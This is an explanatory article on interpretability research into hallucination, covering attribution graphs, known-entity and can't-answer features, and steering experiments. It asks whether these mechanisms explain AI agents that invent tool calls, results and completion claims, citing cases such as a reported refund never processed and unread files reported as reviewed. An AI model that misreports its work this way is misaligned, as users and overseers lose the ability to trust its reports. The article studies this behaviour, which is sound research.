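# Circuit accounts of hallucination and whether they explain the actions AI agents invent

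## Hallucinated facts, invented actions and how circuits are traced

In research on language models, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The familiar cases are errors about the outside world, such as a wrong date, an invented court ruling, or a paper credited to the wrong author. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, also make false statements about their own work. They report searches they did not run and results they did not receive. Interpretability researchers, who study the mechanisms inside trained models, have traced one cause of the errors about the outside world. It is much less clear whether something similar causes agents' errors about their own work.

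Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give an example of a hallucinated fact. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to name one paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real, well known and in Karpathy's field, but he is not one of its authors.

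In a hypothetical example of the other error, a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The agent issues the command, and the tool returns "status: ok" with an empty body, which gives no test count or results. The agent then writes, "All 14 tests passed."

Real cases come close to this. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies logged conversations between developers and coding agents. In one of them, the agent ran a code checker called Biome and filtered its output down to a line saying how many files Biome had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line showed that Biome had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later run turned up a formatting error.

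### The parts of an agent's turn

The language model inside an agent produces only text. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it descriptions of the available tools, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. A simple turn consists of the user's request, the model's call, the tool's result and the model's report. In a long task, the call and result repeat many times before the report.

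Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write this down formally. Let q be the request, s the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and T the set of tools. The model M chooses a tool τ and writes a call c, the tool returns a payload z, and the model writes its response y:

(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

z = τ(c)

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

The same model generates the output in the first and last lines. When it writes y, its context (the text available to it) contains the request, its own call and whatever the tool returned. In the made-up case, c is the test command, z is "status: ok" with nothing after it, and y is the sentence about 14 tests.

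Sethi and colleagues also define payload failure using V_q(z), which equals 1 if the payload z contains valid, usable data for the request and 0 if it does not. A failure is signalled when the response reports an error, such as a timeout. It is unsignalled when the status looks like success but the value is missing, corrupted or cut off. The empty test result is an unsignalled failure, and its nearest counterpart in their benchmark is a payload with an "ok" status, null data and a note that the query returned no rows. Under a prompt modelled on real deployments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly to 8.1% of such payloads. A reply counted as dishonest if the model asserted a value without warning or gave a false reason for withholding it. The hypothetical agent therefore does something that this model did in a minority of trials, so an explanation of invented results must also account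 for why most replies were honest.

### Three kinds of invented action

An invented action is an agent's claim that it did or observed something that did not happen. The term covers three cases, and small changes to the test example produce each one.

An invented call is an agent's claim to have used a tool or taken a step when it did not, such as writing that it ran the tests when it never issued the test command. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checks for this by comparing each final message with the agent's command log to find runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a plainer case, in which an agent sent a new employee a welcome email saying that the staff handbook was attached, but the call that sent the email contained no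 attachment.

Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked for the same thing in file reviews, such as a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened. Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. The second figure covers more than invented calls, though, because it counts both agents that claimed a complete review and agents that didn't mention the unread files.

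The example as it stands is an invented result, a value or outcome that the agent attributes to a tool that did not return it. The command ran, but it did not return the number 14 or the verdict. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) places the error at the agent's first contact with faulty data, when it accepts the data without noticing the problem, before any retry. This finding describes the agent's behaviour and does not show what happens inside the model at that moment.

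A false completion claim is a report that a task has finished or succeeded when it has not. An agent would make one if it told the developer it had repaired a test that still failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Of the 1,730 failed customer-service runs that Advani classified, 616 ended with such a claim. Overstated success was also the largest category for Yang and colleagues, at 69.3% of 339 claims. Their collection starts from claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted to, so it over-represents errors that users can notice. A feature that does not work is easier to notice than a file nobody read.

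*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses "hallucinated action" for something an agent does because of fabricated or misperceived context, such as calling a function that does not exist, whereas an invented action is a false statement about what the agent did. Yang and colleagues use a broader term, "unfaithful report". They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports, but they also count faulty technical explanations, such as a misdiagnosed bug, which an agent can give without inventing any step of its work.

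The made-up report could also be true by luck, since all 14 tests may in fact have passed. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a claim can go beyond the evidence without being false. The report would still contain an invention, because the agent presents something it never observed as an observation.

### Knowledge in the weights and text in the context

The two opening errors differ in where the model could have found the truth. The question about Karpathy doesn't indicate which papers he wrote, so a correct answer depends on knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights are no help with the test report, because training did not include this run of this project's tests. The only relevant evidence is the tool result a few words earlier in the context.

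Sethi and colleagues built this separation into their benchmark by making every account, patient and flight fictional, so that no model could rely on remembered facts. Tosato's criterion also depends on this separation. A researcher can apply the criterion by comparing the report with the transcript, without judging what the agent intended or whether the delivered work is any good.

The rule has exceptions, mostly among false completion claims. In another conversation Yang and colleagues studied, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it in isolation against a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Nothing in the agent's context showed that it would hang; the agent had stated a prediction too firmly. Even with the full records, Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 claims they collected.

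Still, for invented calls and invented results, the evidence is normally in the context, so they need a different explanation from hallucinated facts. A hallucinated fact raises the question of why the model answered when its stored knowledge ran out, and the circuit account is that recognising a name can switch off a default of not answering. With an invented result, the model's knowledge has not run out in the same sense. The model may have missed the empty response body, misread it, or registered it correctly but still reported success because of a strong tendency to do so. A similar default might also be involved, with the model inclined to report missing data unless something familiar, such as "status: ok", suppresses that inclination. This is a conjecture by analogy, and testing it requires examining what the model computes between the result and the report.

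### What is inside the model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new ones one at a time. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next.

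Two kinds of layer do the reading and adding. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which computes an attention pattern that sets how much every position draws on each earlier one, then copies some of the content found there. In the test example, the MLP layers have no direct access to the tool result at the position where the agent is about to write "passed". Anything the model uses about the empty body has to arrive through attention heads, possibly by way of positions in between.

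The neurons in an MLP layer are poor units for explaining a model because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is probably due to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the activity at some point in the model from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which can be active at once. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to reconstruct an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore stand in for that step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes the activity at one point.

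### From transcoder to attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The rebuilt MLP output at layer ℓ is then the sum of the contributions W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′) from all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ. Training penalises two things, the gap between the rebuilt output and the real one, and the number and strength of active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

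Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers produces a replacement model, a rough but more interpretable approximation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that excluded easy cases, and the best one chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time.

To study a particular prompt they bring the approximation closer. They add to each rebuilt output an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt, and they hold the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. With these corrections the activity matches the original exactly for that one prompt. It also becomes possible to divide up the causes of each feature's activity, because with attention fixed the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

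A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

that is, the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is simply the sum of the edges that arrive at it.

The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, covers one prompt and one output token, and shows which features influenced which others and the output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace a path back past them. The attention patterns are held fixed, so the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended to the source position. Kamath and colleagues have since begun to fill this gap.

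The full graph is far too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. Even so, in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) put the graph of a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, at 600 to 5,000 features. They cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one. To make the readable diagrams in publications, researchers also group features with related meanings by hand.

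Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate the method on an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly supplies "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both feed features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

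### Evidence that a model uses what it contains

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them in the original model by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in a model's activity to see how its output changes. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is causal evidence because changing the model's internal activity changed its answer as the hypothesis predicted.

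Activation patching works on a similar principle but needs no labelled features. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies the internal activity at a chosen layer and position from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match the run it was copied from. For the made-up agent, the two inputs could be a turn in which the tool returned a full list of passing tests and one in which it returned nothing. If activity copied from the empty turn makes the agent in the other turn write that it received no results, that activity carries the difference between the inputs that affects the output. Repeating the copy at other layers and positions shows where in the model this difference arises.

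A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from a model's internal activity. One could record the activity just after several hundred tool results, half of them empty, and train a probe to identify the empty ones. If it succeeds almost every time, the information is present in the activity, but the evidence is correlational. The probe may be detecting something that merely goes along with emptiness, such as the length of the result. Even if it detects emptiness itself, the later layers may not use the direction it found, because the residual stream holds much information that doesn't affect the next word. To find out whether they use it, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the direction in turns where the agent acknowledges that the result was empty and checking whether it still does.

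Interventions need their own controls, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter what a model writes. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features of one US state in Gemma-2-2B and amplified those of another, which switched the model's answer to the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Random sets with the same number of features and the same spread across layers produced the switch in 0.7% of cases, and sets chosen only for their high influence in the graph did so in 4.2%. The same procedure succeeded in 18.9% of cases when applied to the first names of painters, so a method that identifies the right features for one kind of question can miss most of the relevant features for another.

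When an agent writes "All 14 tests passed" even though a probe detects the empty result, two explanations remain possible. The information may never have reached the computation that produced the sentence, or it may have reached it and been outweighed by a stronger influence. Adding more of the "empty" direction as the agent writes would help to separate them. If a small addition makes the report honest, that suggests the signal was too weak or arrived too late. But if the report stays the same even after a large addition, the model was apparently not using that direction to decide what to write.

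## How recognising a name switches off the default of not answering

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. This training rewards plausible guesses. A sentence that starts with a person's name and "plays the sport of" nearly always goes on to name a sport, so the model does better on average by naming one, even if it has never come across the person. Developers then fine-tune the model to reply to users as an assistant and not to guess when it lacks the facts.

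Lindsey and colleagues show both tendencies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, by asking about a fictitious person called Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it completed it with "Pickleball" and briefly described the game. They then wrote a conversation in which a human asks an assistant which sport Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer. This time the model apologised, said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name, and declined to name a sport.

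The same model produced both replies. Without the conversation format, it behaved like a base model, so fine-tuning had not removed the tendency to guess. Something inside the model suppressed that tendency when it replied as the assistant.

The graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, calls this result counter-intuitive. One might expect the model to answer by default, with a mechanism that stops it when its knowledge runs out.

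### From the conversation format to the apology

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for "I", the first token of the refusal, which begins "I apologize". In the graph, features related to sports activate features that promote naming a sport, but a stronger competing path promotes "I".

The stronger path runs through the can't-answer features. In ordinary text, these fire where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information to respond. On the Batkin prompt, part of their input comes directly from features that fire on human-assistant conversations, whatever the topic. The conversation format alone therefore pushes the model towards declining. This connection is the main evidence that the model declines by default.

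The default of not answering also receives input from a group of unfamiliar-name features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate this group, and so does a general feature for first names. The model appears to treat any name as unfamiliar by default, unless other features indicate that it is familiar. Nothing in this path corresponds to looking Batkin up and finding no entry.

The label "unfamiliar name" needs some caution. Lindsey and colleagues note that these features fire consistently on last names, and that they based the label on the features' role in the circuit. Someone who saw only the text that activates these features might have called them surname features.

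### How Michael Jordan's name removes the objection

If the can't-answer features are pushed towards activating in every conversation, something must counteract that push whenever the model answers a question. An attribution graph is poorly suited to finding out what, because it shows only active features. When the model answers successfully, the can't-answer features are mostly inactive, so the graph omits them along with millions of irrelevant ones. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the team got round this by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features active in at least one of the two.

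The partner prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answered "Basketball". On this prompt, features specific to Jordan activate another group of features, which fire when someone asks the assistant about people or things it is likely to know about. Lindsey and colleagues label these features "known answer" or "known entity"; here they are both called "known-entity features". The known-entity features inhibit the unfamiliar-name features and the can't-answer features. The Jordan features also inhibit the can't-answer features directly.

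Written as a sum of edges, the whole arrangement fits on one line. Leaving out the many smaller edges and the error terms, the input to a can't-answer feature is roughly

input = w₁·a(conversation) + w₂·a(unfamiliar name) − w₃·a(known entity) − w₄·a(Jordan)

where a and w again stand for activation and connection strength, here for whole groups of features. With Batkin, the two positive terms are large and little opposes them. With Jordan, the negative terms outweigh them, and the feature falls below its threshold or close to it.

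The measured activity is not quite all-or-nothing. On the Jordan prompt, the unfamiliar-name and can't-answer groups were each at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin prompt. But on the Batkin prompt, the known-entity group was still at 28% of its Jordan level, and the model was almost certain to decline. A small amount of known-entity activity is evidently not always enough to make the model answer.

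### Forcing the model to guess and to hesitate

To check the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues steered one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. The strengths below are multiples of a natural activation level, and a negative multiple pushes the features in the opposite direction.

| Prompt | Features steered | Strength | Most likely first token |
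|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | | "I" (start of a refusal), 99.7% |
| Batkin | known-entity | +5× | "Chess", 51% |
| Batkin | can't-answer | −10× | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | unfamiliar-name | −20× | "Chess", 88% |
| Jordan | none | | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | known-entity | −20× | "(", 91% |
| Jordan | can't-answer | +20× | "I" (start of a refusal), 54% |
| Jordan | unfamiliar-name | +20× | "Basketball", 99% |

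The Batkin results fit the circuit well. When the team amplified the known-entity features, the unfamiliar-name and can't-answer features fell to about a third of their normal level or lower, and the probability of a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%. Most of the probability that did not go to chess went to tennis, hockey and cricket. The model named a sport even though the intervention added no information about Batkin. Suppressing either the unfamiliar-name or the can't-answer features had much the same effect.

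The evidence from the Jordan prompt is more mixed. With the known-entity features suppressed, the model no longer answered "Basketball", but it did not apologise either. Instead, it opened a bracket. Some of the continuations, such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", suggest uncertainty about the question, but "Playoffs" does not. Amplifying the can't-answer features directly made a refusal the most likely reply, although "Basketball" kept a probability of 34%.

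Under the formula above, more unfamiliar-name activity should raise the can't-answer features and eventually cause a refusal. The last row shows that this prediction failed for Jordan, where the can't-answer features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level. Lindsey and colleagues report that they could not induce a refusal this way before the steering became strong enough to break the model. Suppressing the unfamiliar-name features was enough to make the model guess about Batkin, so these features seem to matter when nothing counteracts them. Perhaps the inhibition from Jordan's name is too strong, or the features may work only in combination with something that the graph leaves out.

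The intervention strengths are a further reason for caution, because steering at five or twenty times a natural level puts the model in a state it would probably never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that interesting effects required quite high strengths, and conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually steer whole groups of features together and choose the layer where the effect is largest. The results show that these features can move the model's output in the predicted direction, but not how much of the decision the features account for in an ordinary conversation.

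The changes in the model's output are also better evidence than the changes in other features. The steering technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer matches the graph by construction, but the technique does not guarantee that the model will start writing "Chess".

### The misfire with Andrej Karpathy's name

The researchers had to force the model to guess about Batkin. To explain a hallucination that occurs naturally, they compared requests for academic papers by Andrej Karpathy and by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote their study.

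When asked to name one paper by Batson, the model apologised and said it could not confidently name one without verifying the information. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. Features for the assistant's role and two features that seem to represent unfamiliar names activated the can't-answer features, and none of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active.

Lindsey and colleagues then activated those known-entity features artificially. At five times the natural level, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers in areas like computer science, but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a nonexistent work on ethical decision-making in business. This shows that the default can weaken by degrees, since the model made general claims about Batson at a lower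 activation level than it invented a title.

With Karpathy, several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active without intervention, though weakly compared with their activity for Jordan, and they inhibited the unfamiliar-name and can't-answer features. The model then wrongly credited him with the ImageNet paper. The features that normally signal that the model can answer had misfired, responding to a familiar name although the model had no reliable answer to the question about his papers.

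Steering supports this reading. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features on the Karpathy prompt, the two opposing groups rose from 16% or less of their reference level to more than half of it, and the model eventually refused to name a paper. Oddly, it still treated Karpathy as a well-known researcher. It asked for more context about which papers the user meant and added that he had written numerous influential ones.

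Most of the time, recognising a name is probably a sensible guide to what the model knows, because a name that appears often in training text usually comes with facts about the person. It fails when the person is famous but the model learned the detail in question badly or not at all. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper assessment of the model's own knowledge or only a plausible guess about what it is likely to know, based on who the question is about, though the Karpathy case favours the latter.

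But the case doesn't fit the misfire account perfectly. Anthropic describes such misfires as cases in which the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Haiku clearly had more information about Karpathy, since it named a paper from his field. In a longer transcript that Lindsey and colleagues print, the model first claims that he wrote the ImageNet paper with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, then partly withdraws the claim and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a 2015 paper that Karpathy did co-write. A correct answer was therefore stored in the weights, but the model gave a different title first. "Misfire" may cover both this failure and cases in which the model has no answer stored.

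Known-entity features were weakly active for both Karpathy and Batkin, but the model answered the question about Karpathy and declined the one about Batkin. The activity of these features therefore can't be the only thing that separates the two cases, and an explanation of the hallucination would need to include whatever else does. Features specific to Karpathy might inhibit the can't-answer features directly, as the Jordan features do, or the wording of the question might matter, since one prompt asks for a sport and the other for a paper.

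Lindsey and colleagues claim only that misfires cause at least some hallucinations. They found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their case studies from those successes. They describe the case studies as existence proofs and a biased sample. One naturally occurring false citation, supported by a steering experiment, is good evidence that the mechanism can produce a hallucination in this model, but it does not show what share of the model's hallucinations start this way.

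### Why the model answers, and why it gives that answer

The circuit explains why the model answers at all, but it does not determine what the model then writes.

The content of the answer comes from other paths. Ameisen and colleagues traced two of them in their 18-layer model for the plain-text prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", to which the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. In one path, the words "plays" and "sport" promote the names of sports in general. In the other, features for Jordan and other celebrities promote basketball and reduce the probability of football. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller one on the other path, so the two operate fairly independently. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a general push to name a sport and a specific push towards basketball both contributed to Haiku's answer about Jordan.

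This suggests that once steering has removed the default, the model answers about Batkin through the general path alone, which produces some sport or other. It has no specific path for him because it has no facts about him. This explains why the model falsely names a sport, but not why it names a particular one. Anthropic reports that the steered model says "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. Chess was already the likeliest sport before steering, with a probability of 0.01%, and suppressing the can't-answer features let that preference through. The circuit doesn't explain why the model preferred chess, or why the same model chose pickleball when it completed a plain sentence.

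The explanation of the paper the model wrongly attributed to Karpathy is similarly informal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the model had committed to an answer, it made the most plausible guess it could from knowing that Karpathy works on deep learning. This is reasonable and fits the title, but their steering experiments tested whether the model would answer, not how it chose the title.

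Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuit that assesses whether the model knows an answer may be different from the circuit that computes it. The first can then signal that the model knows the answer even when the second can't produce a reliable one. If the model decided whether to answer by checking that it had retrieved an answer, a failed retrieval would lead to a refusal. They list as open questions how the error happens and whether the model has any other mechanism for catching it.

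An analogous circuit could at most explain why the coding agent that reports 14 passing tests stated a result instead of reporting that it had none. It would not explain the number 14, which might come from an earlier test run in the context or from the way such reports usually read. It is also unclear what would trigger the circuit in place of a familiar name. Lindsey and colleagues observe that the known-answer features appear quite general and respond to more than famous names, but they do not know how the model works out that it has an answer. All of their prompts were short questions about people. They also conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for assessing their own knowledge, in which case a familiar name might have less effect than it did in Haiku.

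## Tests of the account in other models

Lindsey and colleagues studied Haiku, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic has not released, so outside researchers cannot repeat their experiments on it, but they can look for the same mechanism in open models. Some months before the Haiku study appeared, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* that they had found features in Google's open Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model knows the name it is reading. Later work confirms that such a signal affects refusals, but casts doubt on whether declining to answer is the default in most models.

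### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database, with facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 complete sentences about these facts. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore reflect what the model can recall, although lucky guesses, for example about a song's genre, could make some of them wrong.

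Next, they used sparse autoencoders to examine the residual stream at the last token of each name. They gave every feature a separation score:

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

Here f is the fraction of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that detect unknown names. The team ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, to avoid features that work only for cities or only for songs.

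The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, from around layer 9 in the smaller model. One known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

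Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found one in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning. Vicentino measured how well the feature separates known from unknown names by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random name from one group above a random name from the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The feature scored 0.814 and an ordinary linear probe scored 0.887, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

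### Steering refusal and invention in Gemma 2

The team then asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused almost every time when they amplified the unknown-entity feature. Amplifying the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could produce the error that Lindsey and colleagues later induced with Batkin. Without steering, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when the team amplified the known-entity feature.

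These interventions were strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Another experiment avoided that problem by altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction when it declines. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama.

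The replies about Leo Barnhorst, a player whose name the smaller model does not recognize, show how narrow the useful range of steering can be. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. As the team amplified the unknown-entity feature, the model first replied that it had no access to such details, then that it could find no information about him. With still more amplification, it described him as a professional soccer player. The Berlin reply also bears on the question of default behavior, because this chat model guessed about an unfamiliar name without any steering.

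The autoencoders were trained on the base model with ordinary text, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model, which Google's developers had fine-tuned on examples that encourage such refusals. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably reused an existing mechanism. In their account, the base model already had a signal for whether a name was familiar, and chat training connected that signal to refusing. The weight-editing result supports this, since removing a direction found in the base model also removed many of the chat model's refusals.

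### Recognition also affects retrieval

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to trace how Gemma 2 recalls a fact. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads copy attributes from that token to the position where the model answers. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller model, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and amplifying the known-entity feature increased it.

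Recognition therefore influences both the decision to answer and the retrieval of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that separate circuits might handle the two in Haiku. The circuits may also be separate in Gemma 2, but they share an input, so a misfire could both weaken the refusal and make the later heads read more from a name that carries little information.

Other results show that a model can have internal information that its answer is likely to be wrong and still answer. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the smaller Gemma 2 model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. The team also examined questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had chosen to answer. Just before the reply began, one feature separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature activates on phrases about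 undisclosed or unknown information. The evidence is correlational, but it indicates that some information about the coming error was present before the model wrote anything.

### Familiarity and refusal as separate directions

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (July 2026), Brzezinka asked whether a model's familiarity with a name comes in degrees. The steering part of the study used Gemma-4-12B and three groups of 42 names: well-known Polish athletes, obscure real ones and invented ones. Brzezinka measured familiarity by how concentrated MLP neuron activity was at the last token of the question, in a layer chosen for separating well-known names from invented ones.

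The model declined to answer about seven of the well-known athletes, mostly those with low familiarity scores. The score predicted these refusals with an AUROC of 0.955 (95% interval 0.878 to 1). Seven refusals are few, but the result fits a graded signal better than a simple switch. Among the obscure and invented names, the score barely predicted which ones the model would refuse to answer about, while activity in later layers predicted this almost perfectly.

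This pattern suggested that the model represents familiarity in the middle layers and refusal later. Brzezinka extracted a direction for each. The familiarity direction, at layer 30, is the average activity for well-known names minus the average for the other two groups. The refusal direction, at layer 44, is the difference in activity between refused and answered questions about unfamiliar names. The cosine between the two directions is −0.14, where 1 would mean they are the same and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

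Steering along the familiarity direction to make well-known athletes seem unfamiliar raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Steering the opposite way lowered refusals about unfamiliar names from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Steering along random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, and it garbled the text at high strengths. Steering along the refusal direction could lower refusals about unfamiliar names to 36%, but it had no effect on well-known ones.

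This evidence is limited because Brzezinka steered at every position while the model wrote, and tested the directions on the same names used to find them. The experiment shows that the familiarity direction can control refusal in Gemma-4-12B, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse.

The signal does not seem to depend on the question's language. In six models, probes trained on Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of their accuracy when Brzezinka translated the question into English but left the name unchanged. Steering may transfer less well between languages. In an informal 2026 test on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, doubling the features for Michael Jordan in English made basketball the most likely sport for the fictitious Batkin, but doubling them in Arabic broke the output.

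Brzezinka's wider comparison shows that a model can distinguish real names from invented ones without acting on the difference. The study covers twelve models from four families, and probes could tell the two kinds of name apart in all four families. But when Brzezinka sampled 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. Qwen3-14B never refused, although it gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real names. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, never refused either, although its familiarity signal tracked a name's popularity most closely.

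### The margin between answering and declining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the case of a model that registers that it lacks an answer but gives one anyway. They looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it commits to an answer or abstains. Their main experiments cover ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

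They read the decision from the logits for the first token of the reply. Seventeen tokens count as the start of an abstention, among them "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unclear". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. For a question x, the margin is

Δ(x) = z_c*(x) − z_a*(x)

where z_c* is the highest logit among the answering tokens and z_a* the highest among the abstaining ones. A positive margin means that the model's most likely first token begins an answer. The sign of the margin matched the complete reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that began as an answer and then changed course.

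Because attention heads and MLP layers all add their output to the residual stream, the margin can be written as a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x)

Here v_k is the direct contribution of component k, which is either one attention head or one whole MLP layer, and κ is the combined contribution of the token embeddings and constant terms. A positive v_k favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. These components are much coarser than the features in an attribution graph.

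Nguyen and colleagues tested which components matter by giving each candidate a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They froze the model's weights and adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from the resulting gate values, they ran the procedure twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. The gates of irrelevant components open or close with the pressure. They call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays shut despite the pressure to open.

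The two groups make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the correct sign in 88.4% of cases.

The questions came from three benchmarks. The table shows error rates averaged over the ten models, calculated from the figures Nguyen and colleagues report for each model.

| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
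|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | No definitive answer exists | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage supplied does not contain it | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A document needed for the answer is missing | 10% | 42% |

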